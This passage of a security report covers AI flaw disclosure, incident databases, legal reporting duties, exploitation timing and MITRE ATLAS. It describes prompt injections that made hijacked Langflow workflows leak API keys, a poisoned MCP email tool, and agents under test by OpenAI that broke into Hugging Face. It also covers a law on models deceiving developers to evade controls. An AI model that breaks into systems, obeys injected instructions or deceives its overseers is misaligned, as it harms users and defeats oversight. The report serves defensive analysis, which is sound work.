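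One connection is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's experts will review incoming reports and can assign CVE identifiers. This is probably the most valuable part of the system so far, because the experts can follow up when a maker doesn't answer.

Making reports easier to send could create new problems. Security researchers warned that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood recipients, who already get too many duplicates. They suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings. Each extra recipient might also leak a flaw before it is fixed. Better handling of flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers, as the travel assistant's might, remains future work for FLARE-AI.

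### Databases of AI flaws and incidents

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it belongs in the database and whether it describes a new event. Each entry groups the reports of one event and names the system's alleged developer, the organisation that used it and the people it harmed. The facts in most entries come from news reports. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted 233 incidents from this database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The growth could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from the press.

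The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, takes submissions directly from people who find flaws, so it can include flaws the press hasn't reported. The non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it and sorts entries under security, ethics and performance. An entry typically identifies the affected model, describes the failure and cites evidence. A listing doesn't mean that the maker has confirmed the flaw. Longpre and colleagues recorded no arrangement at either AVID or the AI Incident Database for passing reports on to affected makers, so a researcher who uses either should contact the maker separately.

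The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software gathers news stories from around the world and sorts them into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it could. The monitor is fast and broad, but it leaves out anything the press has missed, and the software may sort stories wrongly. The 29-field framework in the table is a separate OECD project. It has no public form yet, though some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally.

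MITRE's incident sharing is closer to what a security team needs. It is part of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and concentrates on deliberate attacks. Its reporting form covers technical details such as the attacker's methods and the weaknesses behind an incident. MITRE shares the reports with other organisations, but the form has no option to make them public. Companies may therefore be more willing to describe an embarrassing break-in, but defenders who don't take part are left out.

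These differences make it hard to say which collection is the most active. The OECD's total depends partly on how many news outlets its software scans, and outsiders can't count the reports companies send privately to MITRE. A single AVID entry could help more defenders than 50 news stories about chatbots. A team that runs Flowyard would probably learn most from MITRE's reports if it could get them. The AI Incident Database is better for learning how products like the CV scorer have harmed people elsewhere.

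### Whether to extend the CVE system or build another

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for extending the CVE system. Companies already have staff, software and contracts built around CVE identifiers, so a new kind of CVE entry would reach them sooner than a new database would. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, says the CVE Program leaves out harmful items such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. This slightly overstates the gap, since a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious, but a dataset poisoned from the start would be hard to fit into the program.

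In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government also encouraged sharing known AI vulnerabilities through existing cybersecurity mechanisms. In January 2025, CISA had issued a playbook for sharing information about threats to AI, with one checklist for attacks in progress and another for new vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

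In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee call for a structured way to disclose algorithmic flaws that go beyond security. In an earlier version of the paper, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that models need a separate process from ordinary software because a problem with a model has to meet a standard of statistical validity, since one bad answer may be chance, and because concerns about bias and trustworthiness extend beyond security. Many serious reports of bias in the news wouldn't meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability.

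In 2024 the organisers of a public test at the DEF CON hacking conference tried such a process. Participants got a description of what a model was for, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues take this to show that the process is feasible at scale. That may be true, but a panel at an organised event is much easier to arrange than one that can overrule a company that never agreed to it.

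Longpre and colleagues also overstate how badly the CVE system has done. They write that it contained only two CVEs related to machine learning. Even allowing for errors in Maugeri's classifier, his estimate of about 670 records for attacks on model behaviour makes a total of two very hard to believe.

The case for giving an AI flaw a CVE identifier depends largely on what readers can do with the entry. An identifier would help a company find and delete a backdoored model, which is a good reason to extend the CVE system to malicious models and datasets. The same company would probably have much less use for a separate identifier for each new jailbreak of a hosted chatbot. The model's maker needs that report, and so do other makers whose models might share the flaw. Adding thousands of such entries to the CVE catalogue would create more work for people who already can't keep up.

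A weakness of a separate system is that nobody has to read it. If someone reports a fault in Flowyard as "harmful behaviour" and the report never reaches a CNA, Flowyard's users may never hear of the fault. The link between FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could help, because someone at CERT/CC can notice that a chatbot's strange answer comes from a fault in a product and give the fault an identifier. This seems better than making every reporter choose a system in advance, but it depends on a small team having time to look.

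### When the law requires a report

All the reporting described so far in this section is voluntary, but several laws now require companies to report certain events to governments. These laws differ in what triggers the requirement, and most don't apply to researchers who find flaws.

| Law | Who has to report | What sets it off | Recipient | First deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of digital products on the EU market | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
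| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Probably from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
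| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | The state | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) matters most for makers of AI platforms. After the first warning, a maker, wherever it is based, must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that the maker must tell affected users, and that these duties cover products already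 on the market, although most of the Act applies only from December 2027.

The reporting period starts when a maker becomes aware of an "actively exploited vulnerability". *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, Springlex's copy of the legal text, defines this as a vulnerability for which there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it against a system without the owner's permission. A honeypot operator's record of strangers attacking Flowyard servers would arguably start the period, but the researcher's private demonstration against Flowyard wouldn't. Giving Flowyard away wouldn't exempt a company that markets it under its own name.

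The duty is less clear for prompt injection. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" of a product, which fits an assistant that follows instructions in strangers' emails. If thieves used such an email against a real customer, Flowyard's maker would have trouble justifying not reporting it on the grounds that models normally follow instructions. A chatbot that exists only as a website might fall outside the Act, which covers a maker's servers only as part of a product.

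ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the website through which makers report. One submission goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries. The European Commission says the national team may delay sharing in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds. This option is important because the reports can describe unfixed flaws that attackers are using.

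Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects have a similar reporting duty to the extent that they take part in developing a product. According to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, this duty begins for them only on 11 December 2027. Until then, a foundation that supports a popular inference server does not have to tell ENISA about an attack it knows of, while a company that sells a product built on that server must report it within 24 hours of learning about it.

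The EU's AI Act covers harm whether or not anyone attacked the system. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident once they have established that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Establishing the cause could be difficult when an assistant followed a hidden instruction and there is no record of why it acted.

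Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, whose rules the EU has postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, and most of the Act's remaining provisions began to apply in August 2026. The duty most likely has no practical effect until a system can legally be high-risk, but a provider with a serious incident before then should take advice.

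The recruiter's CV scorer would be one of these systems. From December 2027 its provider would probably have to report any illegal discrimination against applicants by the scorer. It probably wouldn't have to report a hidden line that got one unqualified person an interview, even though that is the clearer security failure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* shows that providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

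Article 55, which the EU did not postpone, already requires the largest AI laboratories to report serious incidents. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The law sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models calls for a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. The AI Office can now fine providers of these models, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended law.

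California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies have done. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Copying a model's weights without hurting anyone would not be a reportable incident under this list.

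None of the American laws in the table would cover Flowyard's maker, because it doesn't train frontier models. An attack on its customers in California might still fall under older laws on stolen personal data.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) covered it together with reports from METR and Redwood, two outside organisations that study AI risks.

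The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began about two months after the attack. If the same attack happened now, the duty would fall on the maker of any product whose vulnerability the agents had exploited. That maker would have to work out whether an agent that nobody told to attack is legally a "malicious actor".

California's law already applied to OpenAI, but it required a report only if the breach fit one of the four kinds of incident. The fourth is the most plausible, but it applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. In that case, counting from 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. The EU's five-day deadline, also counted from 20 July, would have been 25 July if the breach was serious enough and the code of practice covered the models involved. Companies send both kinds of report to the authorities privately, so the lack of a public copy doesn't show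 whether OpenAI made one.

Hugging Face's customers needed to hear about the break-in quickly so they could check their own accounts and keys. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, although none of the five duties in the table required it to do so at the time.

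## How fast attacks follow publication

Attackers began using a flaw in Langflow, an open-source agent builder, within 20 hours of the flaw's publication in March 2026. A flaw in Flowise, a similar tool, was public for about seven months before anyone saw an attack on it. People cite cases like Langflow's to argue that defenders have no time left to respond, and cases like Flowise's to argue that most warnings are exaggerated.

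In much of this argument, people mix up four measures of pace: the number of flaws published, the number exploited, the time from publication to first exploitation, and how often new kinds of technique appear. Any of them can change while the others stay the same.

The number of published flaws mostly reflects how much work people put into finding and recording them. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), GitHub and VulnCheck both added records for old flaws in 2026, which inflated the total. Dips in the count are often due to analysts being ill or on holiday. The count also leaves out many flaws in hosted services, because providers often fix these without requesting an identifier.

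The number of exploited flaws on record depends on who is watching for attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), found that 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, largely in WordPress plugins, which several companies specialise in monitoring. Attackers do favour these systems, but attacks on a product that nobody monitors can go unrecorded for months.

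Time to exploitation is known only for flaws that someone was monitoring when the attack came. It measures the time to the first attack anyone noticed, so the true figure may be shorter. The starting point also varies between sources. VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE record, but Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that attackers exploited some flaws after a public advisory but before the CVE record came out. In VulnCheck's figures, these flaws look as if they were exploited before any warning.

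New attack techniques are the hardest to count, because someone has to decide that a method is new, and it can take months or years to appear in catalogues. They are also much rarer than new flaws. Most of the methods attackers used against Langflow in 2026 were decades old.

### The counts for 2026, and the forecasts

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. Another counter, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025, with seven weeks of the year left.

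Forecasters expected much less growth. In February FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, gave a median forecast of about 59,000 CVE records for the year, with a 90 per cent interval reaching almost 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000 in June. By late September more than 67,000 records had appeared, and CISA relayed a projection of 96,000 for the year, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. VulnCheck's count passed 96,000 within about seven weeks.

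The interval in FIRST's February forecast includes 100,000, but its upper limit is twice the median, so it isn't much help to someone deciding how many analysts to hire. At August's pace of 10,740 records a month, the year's total would be near 117,000, just below that upper limit, and publication seems to have sped up since August.

VulnCheck had also added 1,363 flaws to its own catalogue of exploited flaws by mid-November, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published. This is not the share of new flaws that attackers use, because the two groups only partly overlap and many of the 1,363 were published in earlier years. In the first half of 2026, about 30 per cent of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

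The stable ratio also hides a change during the year. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that CISA's list showed no rise in exploitation. But if VulnCheck's November total follows the same rules as its June one, it added another 868 exploited flaws in four and a half months, or more than 190 a month, compared with about 83 a month in the first half. Some of this may come from VulnCheck watching more products. Still, anyone who uses the mid-year figures to argue that exploitation isn't keeping up with publication should check the later ones.

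### Google's study of discovery and exploitation

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, compares the flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 with those the group knew attackers had used. It also includes the group's own risk ratings for the flaws and identifies those that AI had probably found.

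Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, an average of 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or 10.5 a month. Only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been attacked.

This is about a sixth of VulnCheck's ratio, even though both companies say they count exploitation in the wild. Google appears to count only flaws from the same year, whereas VulnCheck includes older ones and accepts reports from many outside sources. Google's percentage will also rise with time, because flaws published in late August had only days to be attacked before the data ended.

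Google Threat Intelligence Group defines zero-days as flaws attacked before a public patch is available. These rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws shows that those with a patch already available rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. The study raises the possibility that attackers are using language models to compare software versions and read advisories.

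August alone also raised the 2026 zero-day average considerably. The month had 22 zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the average would be between nine and ten, close to the previous year's average of eight.

In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated "high risk", and in the first eight months of 2026 they exploited 75. They exploited flaws with other ratings at the same rate in both periods, 8.25 a month (99 in 2025 and 66 in 2026), so the entire increase was in high-risk flaws. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, told Greig that a high-risk rating means an attack would have a notable, direct effect, face no major obstacles, and usually work reliably and on a wide scale.

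Attackers may have become better at picking such flaws, or may have had more to pick from. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. The study also warns that attackers exploit only tens of flaws a month, so one attacker's campaign or one maker's batch of fixes can move the figures.

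### Flaws in AI products and flaws that AI found

In headlines, "AI vulnerability" can mean a flaw in an AI product, such as Langflow, or a flaw that an AI tool found in another product. For example, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software in early 2026. A few flaws fit both meanings because an AI tool found them in an AI product.

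Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. Frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, had 782 of the flaws from that year. Software for serving models, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, had 212. In nearly a quarter of these, the server accepted requests without a login or let outsiders send requests through it.

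These are probably the best counts available, but they depend heavily on what counts as AI software. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found AI-related flaws by searching for keywords, and adding one keyword, "openclaw", the name of an AI agent, produced another 536 flaws. This troubled the analyst so much that he was reconsidering whether to keep publishing the figure.

Google says that attackers have exploited only a few of the flaws in AI software, and that it has not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on ten of them. The products included Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM, Ollama and Ray. The count of 28 is more useful to a team that runs such software, because a list without lesser-known projects may omit the one the team uses.

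The 28 AI flaws make up nearly 6 per cent of all the exploited flaws VulnCheck counted in that period. AI software accounted for roughly 2.5 per cent of the flaws Google counted as published in 2026. Attackers may therefore favour AI products, perhaps because these products hold keys and give access to computing power. But the two companies' definitions differ too much for the comparison to prove this preference.

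Flaws that AI found elsewhere are harder to count, because CVE records have no standard label for them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI is behind most of the year's growth in CVEs. But by 9 November VulnCheck had credited only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the total. At mid-year, Garrity could attribute 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery. If Bressers is right, most of the AI-found flaws must come from people and companies that don't say how they found them.

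Attackers had used 14 of Garrity's 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the rate for flaws in general. Google found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers tend to point their AI agents at important systems. One group of attackers used the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven.

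### The Langflow series

Langflow is the best-documented case of repeated attacks on one AI platform. Its workflows can contain Python code, so the product is meant to run code. Its security depends on controlling who can supply that code and whose workflows they can run.

| Flaw | The fault in general terms | Attacks known by | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A stranger can submit code, which the server runs | Before March 2026 | Listed |
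| CVE-2026-33017 | A public workflow accepts a visitor's code in place of its own | 18 March 2026, within 20 hours of publication | 25 March |
| CVE-2026-5027 | An uploaded file can land anywhere on the server | Mid-June | Not listed at VulnCheck's mid-year report |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Gives an attacker a way into the server | Mid-year | Not listed at VulnCheck's mid-year report |
| CVE-2026-55255 | A logged-in user can run another user's workflow | 25 June | 7 July |
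| CVE-2026-9198 | An attacker can run code remotely | August | August |
| CVE-2026-0768 | A stranger can run code | 1 September | Apparently not by 30 October |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | A stranger can bypass security checks or run code | No attack on record with CISA by 30 October | Not by 30 October |

The researcher Aviral Srivastava reported CVE-2026-33017 on 26 February. Langflow published its advisory 19 days later, on 17 March, and the first attacks came before anyone had published an exploit. According to Srivastava's explanation, reported by The Hacker News (2026), the flaw resembled the one from 2025 because both let a stranger's code reach the same Python-running command in Langflow, with no limits on what the code could do.

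A login requirement can protect the entry point that attackers used in 2025, but visitors are meant to use public workflows without logging in. Srivastava said the real fix was for the server to stop accepting a visitor's version of the workflow and run only the one its owner had stored.

CVE-2026-5027 let an attacker choose where an uploaded file was saved, because Langflow didn't check the file's name properly. Tenable, which found the flaw, tried three times to reach the maintainers before publishing in late March. Garrity reports that attackers who got in through this flaw or CVE-2026-0769 collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They also installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines.

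An attacker needed an account to exploit CVE-2026-55255. Langflow checked that the user had logged in, but not that the workflow belonged to them. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes one attacker who used this flaw and CVE-2026-33017 on the same server in the same week. On a server with one owner, the ownership flaw added nothing, since the attacker could already run any code through CVE-2026-33017. It matters more on a shared service that keeps each customer's code in a separate compartment, because Langflow would run the victim's workflow with the victim's keys and the compartments wouldn't prevent it. The attacker also combined this old kind of access flaw with a much newer kind of attack, inserting a prompt that told the hijacked workflows to leak their API keys.

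CISA listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, in August. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which let attackers run Python code without logging in.

The largest batch came on October 28 and 29. IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, published a bulletin about four flaws on the first day and records for 29 more on the second. Two of the first four were rated 9.8 for severity and could be exploited without an account. Both affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), a public Metasploit module already cited one of the flaws, a login bypass. The module could connect without a password and list a server's tools, but it didn't run code on the server.

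Version 1.13.0, the only version that fixes the four flaws, came out on 22 October, six days before IBM described them. During those six days, anyone could have looked for the flaws by comparing it with the previous version. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but still contains the flaws, so administrators who chose the smaller update out of caution remained exposed.

IBM attributed one of the four to an incomplete repair of Langflow's automatic login. This setting gives every visitor full control as a "superuser" without a password. Langflow's code includes a warning that the setting is only for development, but it was on by default until version 1.13. Repairs that rely on a login do little to protect a server with this setting on.

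New features also added entry points for attackers. IBM traced one of the October flaws to the part of Langflow that offers workflows as tools to other AI applications through MCP. Langflow's developers had closed individual entry points, but each new one that led to the code-running part needed its own check, which a developer could forget to add. Removing strangers' ability to supply code, as Srivastava recommended for public workflows, is safer than relying on a check at every entry point.

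### Flowise, and the cost of waiting

The Flowise flaw, CVE-2025-59528, also let attackers run code, but the first known attack came about seven months after disclosure, compared with 20 hours for Langflow.

Attackers may have ignored Flowise, or they may have tried the flaw when nobody was watching. Langflow already had a history of attacks by March 2026, so criminals had a reason to follow its advisories and Sysdig had a reason to run decoys. The seven months are best treated as the maximum time attackers took, because an earlier victim without good logs might never have noticed the attack.

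A team that waited for CISA to list the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 before patching would have been exposed for at least seven days after the first recorded attempts to exploit it. CISA then gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix the flaw, and a company that followed the same deadline could have been open to attack for three weeks.

A team that installs updates once a month would have done no better. If it followed Microsoft's schedule of patching on the second Tuesday, it would have patched on 10 March, a week before the advisory, and not again until 14 April. That would have given attackers about 27 days. Choosing a different monthly date is unlikely to help, since any such date has less than a 3 per cent chance of falling within the first 20 hours after an advisory.

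A team that waited for CISA to list CVE-2026-55255 would have started patching 12 days after the first observed attack. A team that patches on the second Tuesday of each month would have started 19 days after the attack, though it would have been safe if it had already installed version 1.9.2 in an earlier round. CISA had apparently still not listed CVE-2026-0768 by 30 October, 59 days after Arghire's report.

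A team on the same monthly schedule that installed the Flowise fix at its first opportunity after disclosure would have been protected about six months before the first known attack.

The gap in CISA's list extends beyond Langflow. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the year's newly exploited flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12. A team that waited for the list would have missed the other 49, or 80 per cent. VulnCheck sells a competing service and chose which products to imitate, so the proportion might differ elsewhere. But it recorded the attacks directly, and CISA's omissions are easy to check.

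Attackers again moved quickly against OpenEMR, a medical records program unrelated to AI. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November, and attackers hit VulnCheck's decoys within 24 hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days. CISA had listed none of the eight by 4 December. All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a few busy attackers may be enough to produce very short times to exploitation.

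### Whether the time to exploitation is now zero

Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time to turn a fix into an exploit. Some published averages seem to support this, but they vary widely. Recorded Future, a security company, says the average time to exploitation fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to Business Standard. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time from publication to CISA's listing fell from 8.5 days to five, according to The Hacker News.

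These figures describe different groups of flaws. VulnCheck's covers every flaw first known to be exploited in the period, however old:

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
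| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The oldest 55 flaws of 2026 would push an average above 160 days even if attackers had exploited all the others instantly, so an average of 24 hours must leave out the slow cases. Leaving them out may be reasonable for studying the fastest attackers, but the resulting average doesn't describe what usually happens to an exploited flaw, let alone a published one.

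Rapid7's figure depends on how quickly CISA acts as well as how quickly attackers do. It also leaves out flaws that attackers exploit but CISA never lists.

The fall in VulnCheck's median is also weaker evidence of faster attacks than it looks. The share of exploited flaws with evidence of an attack within a month of publication rose only from 38 to 39 per cent. The median fell because fewer of the exploited flaws were more than a year old.

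The median can fall even if attackers don't get faster. Suppose 10,000 flaws are published every year, and attackers first exploit 50 of them in the year of publication and 50 the year after. Half of the flaws first exploited in any year were then published that year. If publication doubles and attackers exploit flaws at the same rate, they will first exploit 100 flaws from the current year and 50 from the year before. The current year's share rises to two-thirds and the median falls, although no single flaw is more likely to be attacked quickly. The number of published flaws grew very fast in 2026, which probably explains some of the fall from 120 days to 80.

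Another statistic measures from a later point, the release of a proof of concept. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of attacks with a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its release. The figure doesn't cover flaws without a published proof, and it depends on which proofs are counted. VulnCheck's researchers have reviewed thousands of supposed exploits, and Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, says their most common reason for rejecting one on GitHub is that it contains no exploit code. Many are write-ups or placeholders that appear to be AI-generated.

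The strongest evidence for a near-zero time between publication and attack comes from individual cases. Langflow and OpenEMR are two of them. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports a third, in which someone attacked a decoy refrigeration controller an hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in the NVD. In all three cases, the attacker could reach the product over the internet. Zero-days are by definition exploited before publication.

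It is sensible to assume that attacks will start as soon as a flaw is published if the product is popular and strangers can reach it, especially if it holds valuable keys, but this is not true of all flaws. Attackers have not been seen to use the great majority, and for 61 per cent of the 495 they did use, the first evidence of use came more than a month after publication. Late detection must account for some of that delay, but it is unlikely to explain the delay for flaws that had been public for years.

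VulnCheck's table also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of faster patching. If a fix had been available for each of the 495 flaws when its CVE record came out, a team that installed every fix a month later would have patched 304 of them before the first known attack. Installing every fix on the day of publication would have added 75 more, or 15 per cent of the total. For the other 116, attacks had already started by the end of that day.

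Defenders of AI platforms may gain more from acting quickly than this suggests, if Google is right that nobody has yet attacked such a platform with a zero-day. Attackers would then start from the same advisory as defenders. With Langflow in March, defenders still had less than a day before attacks began.

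## Catalogues of attack techniques

A company that ran Langflow in 2026 had to install a series of fixes for flaws that let strangers run code on its server. Each fix removed one flaw, but attackers kept using much the same technique of sending code to a part of the server that would run it. An administrator who knew the technique could have taken the server off the open internet before anyone found the next flaw.

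A list of vulnerabilities helps a team decide which version of a product to install, while a list of attack techniques helps it prepare for attacks on products with no known flaw. These include assistants the team has built itself, whose faults may never get a CVE record. Indirect prompt injection, for example, worked against Bing's chatbot in 2023 and Copilot in 2025, and fixing one product did not protect the other.

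### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, it follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. ATLAS also contains mitigations (defences against particular techniques) and case studies. Each case study breaks an attack into steps and matches each step to a technique.

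MITRE publishes its catalogue, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, as a machine-readable file. Version 5.1.0 has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and "AI attack staging", which covers preparations such as training a copy of the victim's model to practise on. Each technique has an identifier, a description, the dates when MITRE created and last changed it, and a maturity label.

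MITRE added the maturity labels in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in a red-team exercise, where testers play the part of attackers.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A single real incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", so the label doesn't show how common the technique is. A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different labels. In version 5.1.0, acquiring public AI artefacts is "realized", but its two sub-techniques, for datasets and for models, are "demonstrated". A team that looked only at realized techniques would miss both sub-techniques.

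### One entry in full

AML.T0110 covers attacks on the tools an agent uses. The description below paraphrases MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. The other details come from a third-party copy of the entry, PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Persistence (keeping a foothold in the system) |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Description | An attacker compromises a harmless tool that an agent already uses, either a built-in one or one connected through MCP. Changing the tool's parameters or description, hiding logic in it or redirecting its output gives the attacker lasting influence over the agent. The tool may then leak data or run commands without raising suspicion. |
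| Case study | Poisoned Postmark MCP server, September 2025 |
| Mitigations | None linked |

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. An attacker registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and published working copies of Postmark's MCP server there. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that blind-copied every email sent through it to their own address.

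A company that read only about this case would remove one package. The technique's description gives it a reason to inspect updates to every tool its agents use, even those that have worked without problems for months. But the entry doesn't explain how, and some of ATLAS's general mitigations would have helped little. For example, restricting what an agent does with untrusted text wouldn't have stopped a tool that sent each email as asked but added a recipient.

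### What the growth of ATLAS shows

People often describe ATLAS's growth by comparing totals, but only some totals include sub-techniques. The 2021 figures come from MITRE (2021), the November 2025 figures from Vectra AI, and the August 2026 figures from EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Both together | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
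| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 140 | 42 |
| August 2026 | Not separated | Not separated | 170 | 57 |

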